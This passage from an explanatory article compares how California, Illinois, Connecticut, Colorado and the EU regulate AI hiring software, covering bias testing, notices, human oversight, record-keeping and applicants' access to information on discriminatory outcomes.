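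California's civil rights regulations instead address the outcome, by applying existing discrimination law to automated systems. They also cover vendors that act as employers' agents and require employers to keep records for four years. They don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system and what it did about the results. The state's separate privacy regulations will give applicants to larger businesses a notice and a right to ask how the software reached its result, but only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The privacy regulations may therefore not cover an employer whose recruiters review the rankings, even if the recruiters almost always agree with the software.

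Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Connecticut bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest rule on employers' liability in any state, but employers elsewhere are already responsible for how they select staff, so Connecticut's rule mainly stops employers from blaming the software.

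Colorado's 2024 law went furthest. It required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and employers to assess each system's effects. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops those duties and relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions, and chances to correct wrong data and ask for human review. These measures are more useful to an applicant whose degree the software missed than to one penalised for a career gap it read correctly.

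The EU AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and divides the duties between vendor and employer. Vendors will have to examine training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that they use it. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned software that infers emotions at work, and the European Commission interprets this ban as covering recruitment.

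EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles applicants to meaningful information about the logic behind them. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor, even if a recruiter sends the rejection.

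An explanation may still not tell an applicant whether her sex affected the result. If an employer truthfully says that a two-year career gap lowered her score by ten points, she still doesn't know that the deduction lowers women's scores more than men's on average. She needs the results for everyone who applied to find that out, and in the United States she may not get them even by suing. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had selected it and used the results in their work.
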